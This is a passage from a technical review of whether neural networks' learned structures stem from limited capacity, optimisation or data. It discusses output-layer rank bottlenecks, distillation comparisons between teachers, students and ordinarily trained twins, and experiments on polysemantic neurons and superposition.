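Even if a narrow output layer doesn't make a model deteriorate, it may still raise the loss. To measure this, Godey and colleagues took several trained models, including Pythia-1B and Llama-7B, and froze everything except the output layer. They replaced that layer with the product of two matrices,

W = AB

where A has V rows and r columns, and B has r rows and as many columns as the hidden vector has entries. The rank of W is then at most r. They trained the new layers on about 150 million tokens for many values of r, choosing the best learning rate each time.

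Perplexity became noticeably worse once r fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. The hidden vectors stayed the same, so the new output layer caused the damage. The test may overstate the harm, because the frozen layers could not adapt to the new output layer. A network trained with a narrow output from the start might learn hidden vectors that suit it.

A second experiment did let the other layers adapt. Godey and Artzi trained eight models from scratch on about 11 billion tokens. All had the same six-layer body with a stream width of 4,096, and only the rank of the output layer differed. The table shows results for six of them. Lambada tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

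| Rank of the output layer | 32 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average test score | 41.4 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| Lambada perplexity | 407 | 73 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 37.3 |

Here too, the gains become small at around 1,000 dimensions but don't disappear. Liu and Gore's fit to Pythia still shows a clear gain from doubling a stream width of 2,048, but most of that gain probably comes from other layers. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, slightly below the threshold of around 1,000, so its output layer may raise its loss somewhat.

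Godey and colleagues also tried to estimate the rank of language itself. They counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens in three text collections, then measured how well a matrix of lower rank could reproduce the table of probabilities. About 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. These figures are weak evidence about the rank a model needs. The theoretical limit applies to log-probabilities, but the table contains probabilities. A four-token sequence that occurs only once also appears to have only one possible continuation, which can inflate the estimated rank. In Pythia-1B, output layers that approximated the original matrix poorly still gave an acceptable loss.

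### The gradient account

The output layer might also limit what the rest of the network can learn. Backpropagation calculates how the loss depends on each layer, starting from the output and working backwards. The error in the scores has one entry for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Each entry is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. The output matrix reduces this error to D numbers before it reaches the layers below.

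Suppose h is zero in the four-word example, so every word has a probability of 1/4. The error, averaged over contexts in which king and woman are equally likely, is −1/4 for those two words and +1/4 for queen and man. These errors cancel exactly when they are multiplied by the word vectors and summed. The layers below therefore receive no gradient, although the predictions are wrong. The word vectors also receive no gradient while h is zero, because their gradient is proportional to h.

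Godey and Artzi measured this compression in five model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3. They split the error into a part that passes through the output matrix and a part that does not, and found that the blocked part was 95–99% as long as the whole. Because the two parts are at right angles, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. The part that gets through is therefore 14–31% as long as the original, rather than the 1–5% that simple subtraction would give. They argue that losing the blocked part makes training much less efficient.

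Their experiment with eight output ranks fits this account. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. But a low-rank layer restricts both the scores a model can produce and the gradient the layer sends back, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Godey and Artzi tested the output layer with an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. In theory, two dimensions are enough for this task. They trained networks with a hidden width of 576 on 41 million tokens and increased the vocabulary from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size no learning rate they tried worked.

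Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, proposes a simpler cause. Each sequence has 64 positions but only one distinct symbol, so at the largest vocabulary the network sees about five independent sequences per symbol. In Murugan's test, a small model had to learn an arbitrary partner for each symbol from 131,072 training positions. It got every answer right when each position was drawn separately, but only 26.6% when each draw filled 64 positions.

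His objection is plausible but not conclusive, because his model had to memorise arbitrary pairs, whereas SpamLang can in principle be solved by copying. Copying should be easiest when the network uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, because it then only has to pass its input through. Godey and Artzi tried this and saw little difference, which is weak evidence that the problem isn't simply a lack of examples.

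### Restricting only the gradient

Murugan then restricted the gradient without changing the scores. His networks computed predictions with the full output layer, which received its usual updates. Only the gradient sent to the layers below passed through a lower-rank version of that layer's matrix, rescaled to keep its average size. He compared this with restricting the whole layer, using five random seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each setting. The table shows how much each change raised the loss.

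| Hidden width | Rank kept | Gradient restricted | Whole layer restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting only the gradient harmed training, but restricting the whole layer always harmed it more. Experiments that shrink the whole layer therefore overstate the harm from the gradient alone. The results also don't show whether an ordinary output layer harms training, because Murugan blocked directions that normally reach the lower layers, while the gradient account concerns directions that never reach them.

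The blocked part of the error is still useful because it trains the output layer. When Murugan removed it from that layer's updates, the loss rose by 0.63. He also added thousands of output classes that were never correct, which left the loss almost unchanged. This second result is less informative because a network can quickly learn to give such classes almost no probability, after which they contribute little to the error.

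The largest of these networks had 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of those in *Lost in Backpropagation*, and trained on 1.23 million tokens. The balance between the two effects may differ in larger models.

### Adding a second route to the output

Another way to test the gradient account is to add an output route that loses less of the error during backpropagation. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second route that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. Its error has one entry per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary token, so less of it is lost. Models improved at every size, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. With ordinary attention, the modified models reached the unmodified models' final loss about 1.25 times as fast.

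Most of this benefit vanished when the experimenters kept the copying route but blocked its gradient from reaching the rest of the network. This result is the best evidence so far that the gradient matters in models of realistic size. But blocking the gradient also stops the lower layers from learning vectors that make copying work well, so the loss of benefit may not come from compression.

The copying models also solved SpamLang at every vocabulary size, up to 512,000 symbols. This does not rule out Murugan's explanation, because a network that can point to the previous symbol doesn't need many examples of each symbol. The copying route did not improve models that read single bytes. Their hidden width exceeds their vocabulary of 257 symbols, so it limits neither the scores nor the gradient. Both accounts therefore predict this result.

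### Widening the output of a small model

The most direct test of the rank limit would widen only the output path of a small model. The expansion needs a nonlinear step, because with only a wider linear layer the scores would still depend linearly on the 768 numbers in the hidden vector. For example, a layer could expand the 768 numbers to 3,072, apply a ReLU and compute the scores from the result. The table of scores could then have a rank of up to 3,072. But the error for each context would still have to pass back through 768 numbers, and Godey and Artzi show that this limit applies to any function that computes scores from the hidden vector.

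| Change | Limit on scores | Limit on the gradient to lower layers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the output of a frozen model | Tighter | Irrelevant | Pythia models and Llama-7B |
| Train with a narrow output | Tighter | Tighter | Models with up to 2 billion parameters |
| Narrow only the gradient | Unchanged | Tighter | Models with up to 2.26 million parameters |
| Widen the output nonlinearly | Looser | Still one hidden vector per context | Not tested in these studies |

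Godey and colleagues left more expressive output layers for small models to future work. The copying approach comes closest, but it directly helps only with tokens already in the text, and it relaxes both limits at once.

A good control would be a second small model with the same enlarged matrices but no ReLU between them. It would have the same number of parameters, but the rank of its scores would stay at 768. If only the model with the ReLU improved, a shortage of output dimensions would be a likely cause. The experimenters should also check that adding a nonlinear layer elsewhere doesn't help as much. If neither model improved, the rank of the scores would probably not be what limits the small model, and the gradient account would remain possible. Running both models on the Pythia design until late in training would also show whether a wider output prevents saturation.

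## Comparing distilled models with larger and ordinarily trained ones

Widening part of a network increases its capacity but can also change how well the network trains. Distillation changes only the training signal, so it can show whether a small network could have done better with the same number of parameters, dimensions and bits.

### The three-way comparison

The test needs three networks: a large teacher, a small network trained on the original data, and an imitator that has the same architecture as the small network but learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In a language model, these outputs are the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, whereas ordinary training provides only the token that came next. Many experimenters train the imitator on both.

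Suppose the three networks have these losses on held-out text (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.80 |
| Twin | 3.20 |
| Imitator | 3.05 |

The imitator has the same architecture as the twin and reaches a loss of 3.05, so the twin had not reached the limit of that architecture. The twin's loss is 0.40 higher than the teacher's, and the limit can account for at most 0.25 of this, which is the gap between the imitator and the teacher.

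This argument works only if the loss measures prediction of real text rather than agreement with the teacher, and if the difference is larger than the variation between seeds. It doesn't explain why the twin fell short. Training may have missed a better solution that the data supported, or the twin may have seen too little data. A teacher trained on ten times as much text can pass on some of what it learned from that text. Training another twin on the teacher's data would help separate these causes.

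An ordinarily trained network can perform worse than its architecture allows and still be capacity-limited, because a larger network trained in the same way might also do better. *Rec-Distill* (2026), which studies recommendation models, reports that distillation improved students of every size but barely changed how performance varied with size.

### Shallow networks that learned from deep ones

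The argument goes back to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013). At the time, networks with one hidden layer did worse than deep ones on speech and images, and it was unclear whether the shallow networks could represent equally good solutions.

Ba and Caruana trained an ensemble of nine convolutional networks on TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, then trained shallow networks to reproduce the ensemble's average scores for 183 classes of speech sound. They used the scores from before the softmax because these preserve differences between unlikely classes. For example, the softmax turns scores of 10, 20 and 30 into probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.9999, and a shallow network trained on those probabilities can almost ignore the first two.

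| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | 12 million | Ensemble's scores | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | 180 million | Ensemble's scores | 20.0% |
| Deep, fully connected | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
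| Deep, convolutional | 13 million | Labels | 19.5% |
| Ensemble (the teacher) | 125 million | Labels | 18.5% |

Training the shallow networks to imitate the teacher closed about a third of the gap to it for the smaller network and about 70% for the larger one. This required no additional recordings, because the networks were trained on the same 1.1 million examples with the labels removed.

The smaller distilled model had an extra linear layer of 250 units before the hidden layer, which its ordinarily trained counterpart lacked. This difference doesn't weaken the conclusion, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to a single weight matrix, so the counterpart could represent anything the distilled model could.

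These results also show how an ordinary width sweep can mislead. Giving shallow networks fifty times as many hidden units lowered their error by 1.6 percentage points when they learned from the ensemble, but made them slightly worse when they learned from labels. A sweep that used only labels would suggest that more width doesn't help.

Ba and Caruana saw little evidence that shallow networks lacked capacity, and blamed their training methods. Shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they had learned an accurate function. A teacher's scores can correct some wrong labels and show which classes are easily confused. In another experiment, students with 8,000 and 160,000 hidden units both kept improving as their teachers improved. Capacity still mattered, because the smaller student always did worse than the larger one with the same teacher.

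On CIFAR-10, a network with one convolutional layer and one large hidden layer had an error of 21.8% when trained ordinarily and 14.2% when trained to imitate an ensemble, which had an error of 11.0%. The imitator also trained on a million extra images that the ensemble had labelled. The result still shows that the architecture can do much better than it did with ordinary training, but the ordinarily trained network may just have needed more images.

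### Students that fail to match their teacher

If the imitator in the invented example had also ended at 3.20, that wouldn't show that the small architecture could do no better. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed why in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, where they trained students with the same architecture as their teachers. Such a student has enough capacity to match its teacher exactly, because it could have the teacher's own weights.

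Stanton and colleagues trained a small network, LeNet-5, to copy a teacher with the same architecture on handwritten digits. With enough training images, teacher and student predicted the same label for over 99% of test images. When they repeated this with a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they added synthetic images to the training set.

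The students disagreed with their teachers on the images they had trained on as well as on new ones, and too few examples could explain only the disagreement on new images. Adding 50,000 synthetic images improved agreement on test images but lowered agreement on the training images to 95%. Heavily rotating, flipping and recolouring the training images lowered agreement on them to 60%.

Stanton and colleagues then distilled a 20-layer network into a student that would make identical predictions if it had identical weights. After 300 epochs, the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the training images. Agreement rose only to 83.3% after 5,000 epochs, and switching to the Adam optimiser lowered it.

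To find out whether training was missing a solution, they started students at different points between random weights θ_r and the teacher's final weights θ_t:

θ_s = λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_r

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled in a worse region of the loss landscape than the teacher's. With λ at 0.375, it reached the teacher's region, and the student's agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%. The architecture and training images were the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that optimisation caused the failure. Adding capacity helped much less, as doubling the student's depth raised agreement on test images by only 2 to 3 percentage points when the teacher was an ensemble.

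A student can perform well even when it disagrees with its teacher. Some of Stanton and colleagues' students were more accurate than teachers of the same architecture, whereas a perfect copy would have had the same accuracy as its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses the opposite problem, in which a student gets better at imitating its teacher without getting better at the task.

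The transfer data, the examples on which the student sees the teacher's outputs, can also limit what the student learns. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves in a simple classification model that the data transfer only the part of the teacher's knowledge that they reveal. A student with little capacity can learn only as much of that part as it can represent. For example, if a language model imitates its teacher only on legal texts and then plays chess badly, that is little evidence about its capacity.

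If a distilled student beats the same architecture trained ordinarily, the architecture can perform at least that well. When a student fails, it may lack capacity, but optimisation or the transfer data could also be responsible. A failure is more informative if the experimenters tried hard to make the student succeed. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) describes such an effort for shallow networks, with an ensemble of the best deep networks as the teacher, a large transfer set, and carefully tuned students with about as many parameters as the deep networks.

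### How student size, data and teacher quality combine

The largest controlled study of distillation in language models is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Their teachers and students had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Their losses fitted the formula

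L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L_twin))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. L_twin is the loss that the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so the formula contains all three networks of the comparison. The other symbols are fitted constants. Predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

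The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data. The two factors before it describe how hard the teacher is to imitate, and they grow as the teacher's loss falls. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term of the formula but raises the second, and it produces a worse student once the second effect is larger. The constant d₁ sets the ratio of L_T to L_twin around which the behaviour changes.

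Distillation worked better than ordinary training when the student had a modest number of training tokens. With enough tokens, ordinary training matched distillation from the best possible teacher and did better than distillation from other teachers. Larger students needed more training before this happened. When the compute used to train the teacher was also counted, ordinary training was the better way to produce a single model.

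Busbridge and colleagues explain that distillation changes how a student learns but not which functions it can represent. So if a distilled student outperforms an identical network trained ordinarily, this suggests that the ordinary network had more to learn, and the gap should shrink as both train longer. If both eventually reach the same loss, that loss is a plausible estimate of the architecture's limit, though not proof, because both could be missing the same better solution.

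It is unclear how far this pattern extends beyond language models. In computer vision, Beyer and colleagues found in 2022 that distillation worked best with very long training. Busbridge and colleagues could not explain the difference, but noted that the vision experiments repeated a small set of images many times.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

Researchers call this reversal the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues prove that it can occur in a simplified setting, where the task is to reproduce a sum of independent patterns. The teacher can use only the first m patterns and the student only the first n. Each also has a limit on the total size of the coefficients by which it multiplies the patterns.

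For example, suppose the target contains four patterns, each with a coefficient of 1. The student can use two of them, and the squared coefficients of teacher and student may each add up to at most 2. The squared errors are then:

| Patterns available to the teacher | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 3 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| Student's error | 3 | 2 | 2.07 | 2.17 |

With four patterns, the teacher has to reduce each coefficient from 1 to about 0.71 to stay within its limit. The teacher still improves overall because it now covers all four patterns. The student copies the reduced coefficients but cannot use the two additional patterns, so it gets worse.

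The student's limited capacity is part of the cause, since a student with all four patterns could copy the teacher exactly. But the same student would reach an error of 2, rather than 2.17, if it trained directly on the target. A reversal can therefore depend on limited capacity without showing how well the student's architecture could perform.

Busbridge and colleagues found a similar reversal in small trained networks. A student with 256 units per hidden layer first improved and then got worse as its teachers became wider. The same happened when the teacher's width stayed at 512 and only its amount of training data increased. They conclude that the gap concerns how well teacher and student can learn, which depends on optimisation as well as size. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) adds that a mismatch in reasoning style, such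 as in the length of reasoning chains, can also cause the gap. The name "capacity gap" is therefore somewhat misleading.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found the reversal when they trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 teachers. The table shows the student's improvement over its twin with teachers trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Teacher's parameters | 0.7B | 1.7B | 3.8B | 8.0B |
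|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on text like the training data | 0.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Perplexity on other kinds of text | 4.4% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy on 15 benchmarks | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

Of these teachers, the one with the student's own architecture gave the best results on benchmarks and on other kinds of text. The small differences between the larger teachers may be partly noise, especially since Lu and Liu chose the best of six mixtures of the two training signals separately for each kind of evaluation.

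Their results also include a three-way comparison in which the teacher is no larger than the student. A teacher with the student's architecture, trained on the same number of tokens with a different random seed, improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on text like the training data and by 3.5% on other text. The ordinarily trained twin was therefore probably below its architecture's limit. The student may have improved because its teacher had seen a different sample of the text, which indirectly gave the student more data.

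If a larger teacher makes a student worse, changing the training method can test whether the student's size is the cause. *SOD* (2026) describes such a test with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for it. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one made a 0.6-billion-parameter student less accurate. When the loss gave some steps of the student's output more weight than others, the larger teacher produced the better student. The student's size had not changed, so size alone cannot explain the original decline.

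*Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) reports that a student with 1.7 billion parameters did about equally well whether its teacher had 4 or 14 billion, and suggests that the student may have been too small to learn more. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the student having received the teacher's probabilities for only 16 candidate tokens at each position, which may also have limited what it learned. In *SOD*, a student of the same size did benefit from the larger teacher, although the tasks and training methods differed.

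Another kind of test changes the student's architecture. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, used teachers with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters to train three versions of a student with about 0.4 billion. The first was a standard transformer. The second ran each token through all its layers three times, using the same weights each time. The third was recurrent: it used the final vector of the previous token when processing the next one, which added 3.2% to the parameter count. The table gives each version's loss in bits per byte of text.

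| Student | No teacher | Best teacher | Largest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| Three passes | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| Recurrent | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.851 |

Huang and colleagues take the lack of a reversal in the recurrent student as a sign of greater "effective capacity", by which they mean more flexible computation. The result is weak evidence for a shortage of capacity. The reversals in the other students are only 0.001 to 0.002 bits per byte, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that the differences between architectures are statistically significant. The recurrent student could also carry out computations that the standard one could not, so the result provides little evidence of a shortage of parameters, dimensions or bits.

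### Equal outputs with different internal structure

A student can match its teacher's performance and still work differently inside. Ba and Caruana's largest shallow student had an error of 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network. The student had only one nonlinear hidden layer, so it could not have reproduced the deep network's sequence of intermediate representations.

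Networks with the same architecture can also produce the same output in different ways. In the pruning example, one neuron gave the same output as ten weaker copies of it. Distillation on outputs does not favour the teacher's arrangement over the other.

Stanton and colleagues compared students that started from their teacher's initial weights with students that started from unrelated random weights. Both groups agreed with their teachers on about 77% of test images. The first group's activations were slightly more similar to the teacher's, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

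Researchers applying the three-way comparison to the switch-like neurons in GPT-2 Small would need to examine the imitator's neurons as well as its loss. They could train one network with GPT-2 Small's architecture to imitate a larger model, and train a twin on the same text in the ordinary way. If the twin had switch-like neurons, while the imitator's neurons responded smoothly and its loss was equal or lower, lack of capacity could not have forced the twin to use switches. If both networks had switches, the architecture might require them, or both kinds of training might lead to them.

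## Predictions that separate capacity from optimisation and data

A distilled student can show that an architecture has enough capacity to work without a certain structure, but not why ordinary training produced that structure. To find the cause, experimenters have to vary capacity, training and data separately.

### Three explanations of a learned structure

A structure is capacity-driven if networks of a given size cannot reach their loss without it, and networks with more of a specified resource (dimensions, parameters or bits) would not have it after the same training on the same data.

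A structure in a trained network is optimisation-driven if it comes from the initial weights, the optimiser or a regulariser such as weight decay, and the same architecture could reach an equally low loss without that structure.

It is data-driven if it reflects which features occur, how often and in what combinations. It should then change when those statistics change, even if the network's spare capacity stays the same.

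These causes can combine. Superposition, for instance, needs scarce dimensions and sparse data together. In the quadratic model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, the expected loss is

(k − 1) · Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 · Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, vᵢ its importance and k the kurtosis, which is high for rarely active features. The first term is the error from representing features too weakly or too strongly, and the second is the error from overlap. A higher kurtosis gives the first term more weight, so more overlap becomes worthwhile. With a dimension for every feature, both terms can be zero whatever the kurtosis.

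In the earlier example with five features, three of them share when there are three dimensions and k is 5. None would share if k were 3 or lower, or if there were five dimensions. Removing either the shortage of dimensions or the sparsity therefore ends the sharing, so we can't assign a percentage of it to each cause.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for a structure with a single cause.

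| Change | Capacity-driven | Optimisation-driven | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the network | Fades once there is enough room | May persist or gradually become rarer | Persists |
| Narrow the network | Appears or strengthens in every good run | Varies between runs | Persists while the network still learns the features involved |
| Add information at fixed width | Appears or strengthens | Little change | Little change if the statistics stay the same |
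| Change the initial weights or regulariser | Remains in every run with an equally low loss | Can disappear at the same loss | Remains |
| Train longer | Remains, and may grow as the network fills up | May fade, or remain if training is stuck | Remains or becomes clearer |
| Change feature frequency or correlation at fixed load | Little change in amount | Little change | Changes with the statistics |

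Changing the initial weights or the regulariser can give the clearest evidence against a capacity-based explanation. If a second network with the same architecture, data and loss lacks the structure, then a shortage of capacity did not make the structure necessary. One such network is enough, so experimenters can choose initial weights designed to avoid the structure. For the switch-like neurons in GPT-2 Small, they could penalise abrupt responses and check whether any run reaches the usual loss with graded neurons. If none does, that is weaker evidence for the capacity explanation, because every run may have missed a solution that exists.

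Adding information to the dataset at fixed network width separates a shortage of capacity from problems with optimisation or data, and it avoids retuning the learning rate for a different architecture. With invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, doubling the number of people roughly doubles the information the network must store without changing the sentence templates or the frequencies of cities and employers. Showing each fact as often as before takes twice as many training steps, so a control network should train for that many steps on the smaller dataset.

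Changing the data's statistics while keeping the load fixed is harder, because frequency and correlation also affect how much information the data contain. Two yes-or-no facts that are each true half the time carry 2 bits if they are independent, but only 1 bit if they always agree. To keep the load the same, the experimenters would have to add another independent fact.

### Comparing networks at matched loss

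Networks that differ in width usually also differ in how much they have learned. Suppose a narrow language model ends training at a loss of 3.2 with 50% of its neurons polysemantic, and a wide one ends at 3.0 with 30%. The wide model may have fewer polysemantic neurons because it has more capacity or because it has learned more.

A shorter run of the wide model, ending at the narrow model's loss of 3.2, helps to separate these explanations. If about half of its neurons are polysemantic, the original difference probably came from the wide model's further learning. If the share is already 30%, width is the more likely cause. The shorter run needs its own complete learning-rate decay, since the decay changes a network. The comparison uses the narrow model's loss because the narrow model may be unable to reach the wide one's.

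This comparison complements an ordinary width sweep but does not replace it. Matching the loss separately on frequent and rare features is safer, because rare features hardly affect the average loss.

### Polysemantic neurons with neurons to spare

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) explains how features come to share neurons by accident, using a variant of the toy model of superposition in which each training input has only one active feature. Each feature i has a weight vector Wᵢ, with one entry for each of the m neurons. The network reproduces its inputs exactly if every vector has length 1 and no two have a positive dot product.

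The loss also includes a penalty of strength λ on the neurons' activations, which encourages each feature to use few neurons. Ignoring constant factors and the other features, a positive weight from feature i to neuron k changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) · Wᵢₖ − λ

The first term is proportional to the weight, but the second is the same for all weights. A weight therefore grows if it is above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) and shrinks if it is below. With λ = 0.01 and a squared length of 0.9, this threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows and one of 0.05 shrinks. The threshold rises as the squared length approaches 1, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

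Two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output, and training removes the weaker weight. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, as in the one-unit layer. Sharing the neuron then does not increase the loss, so both features stay there.

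About half of these coincidences survive, which gives roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features in a layer of m neurons. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed fairly well with the formula.

In a width sweep of these networks, polysemantic neurons would disappear as width grows, much as they would if capacity were the limit. But a shortage of neurons would end at a width of 256, whereas accidental sharing continues beyond that and halves with each doubling of width. A more direct test would keep the width at 256 and choose initial weights that link each feature most strongly to a different neuron. If the sharing is accidental, this should remove nearly all of it without raising the loss.

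The activation penalty is also part of the cause. The hidden units are linear, so without the penalty nothing would tie features to individual neurons, and the feature directions could rotate freely, making most neurons polysemantic. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons, as well as regularisation, can lead to incidental polysemanticity.

The data also matter, because opposite weights cause errors only when both features are active, which never happens here. The mechanism therefore predicts less accidental sharing between features that often occur together. Its exact form also requires units that can take negative values, which ReLU neurons cannot.

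### Different neurons at the same loss

Networks with ReLU neurons can also differ greatly in how polysemantic they are without differing in loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, mixed 512 features at random into 64 numbers and trained networks to recover the features. About eight features were active at a time. The networks had one layer of neurons, 1,024 in most experiments.

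Jermyn and colleagues classified each neuron by switching on each feature separately and measuring the neuron's response. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response.

Changing only the learning rate produced networks with almost the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold for monosemanticity. Lower rates produced many more polysemantic neurons. Since the architecture and data were the same, neither the number of neurons nor the 64-dimensional input can have made those polysemantic neurons necessary.

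The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably filter out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to produce more of these neurons by starting all biases near −1. At first no neuron was active, so training could not begin. A small weight decay on the biases then slowly moved them towards zero until some neurons became active. They switched this decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimised the original loss. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their losses were comparable to those of networks with ordinary initial biases.

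These networks still had 33, 65 and 130 polysemantic neurons for inputs of 32, 64 and 128 numbers, or about one per input number. The neurons mainly made a linear adjustment to the outputs. They seem to be part of how the network does the task, so adding more neurons might not remove them.

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons and the initial biases. Networks whose biases started negative became more monosemantic than networks whose biases started near zero.

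| Neurons | Loss of the more monosemantic networks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Between 256 and 512 neurons, networks that avoided polysemantic neurons did slightly worse. This is some evidence that sharing neurons between features helps when neurons are scarce, a view that Jermyn and colleagues say they hold only weakly. With more neurons than features, the polysemantic networks did worse than others of the same size, so optimisation is the better explanation for polysemantic neurons at those widths.

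On a second task, which required networks to compute the absolute value of the difference between two sets of features, networks that were more monosemantic had lower losses. This is even stronger evidence that the architecture did not need the polysemantic solutions, although the comparison was not at matched loss.

When some features were much rarer than others, longer training also increased the number of monosemantic neurons, even after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the average loss. Two networks with the same average loss could therefore have different numbers of monosemantic neurons because one has learned more rare features.

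Making features more frequent reduced the number of monosemantic neurons, and almost none remained once about 128 features were active at a time. This doesn't isolate the data's influence, because the 64 input numbers also had to carry far more features at once.

### Correlated data

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied correlated features by training the toy model on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to reproduce this list from a much shorter vector.

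Overlap between related words can improve the reconstruction. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" point partly the same way, the presence of "December" strengthens the signal for "Christmas", which is often correct. The ReLU and a negative bias can suppress the signal when it is too weak. For 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

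With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 10,000 for an arrangement that relies on the ReLU to remove interference, because each of the 10,000 words needs a direction of length close to 1. An ideal linear arrangement that exploits correlations needs a sum of only 800 in 800 dimensions, so weight decay favours clusters.

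Data, capacity and optimisation all contribute to these clusters. Correlations in the text determine which words belong together, and either a narrow layer or weight decay makes it useful to represent those correlations. An experimenter who varied only the width would attribute the clusters to capacity, while one who varied only the weight decay would attribute them to optimisation.

A structure can also disappear as width increases, before there are enough dimensions for every feature. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With 6 to 10, they formed opposite pairs. With 12, each feature had its own dimension. The loss of the circle at 6 dimensions therefore marks a change in how the features share dimensions.

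Which features overlap can give further clues to the cause. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects relationships in the data. In one of its examples, the features of a hand game interfere with one another, as do the features of coins, but the two groups do not interfere with each other. If the same related features overlap in every training run, the data are a likely cause. Accidental overlap should involve unrelated features, in pairs that differ between runs. A shortage of dimensions could also produce different pairs, so this test does not distinguish a shortage from an accident of training.

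Experiments on correlation should also control how often features occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders results from co-occurrence, not correlation. Two independent features that are each active half the time occur together in 25% of inputs, whereas two features that are each active 1% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, occur together in only about 0.5%. Sparse autoencoders are tools for analysing networks, so this result may not apply to the networks themselves, but it means that a mixture of features in an autoencoder's output may come from the autoencoder.

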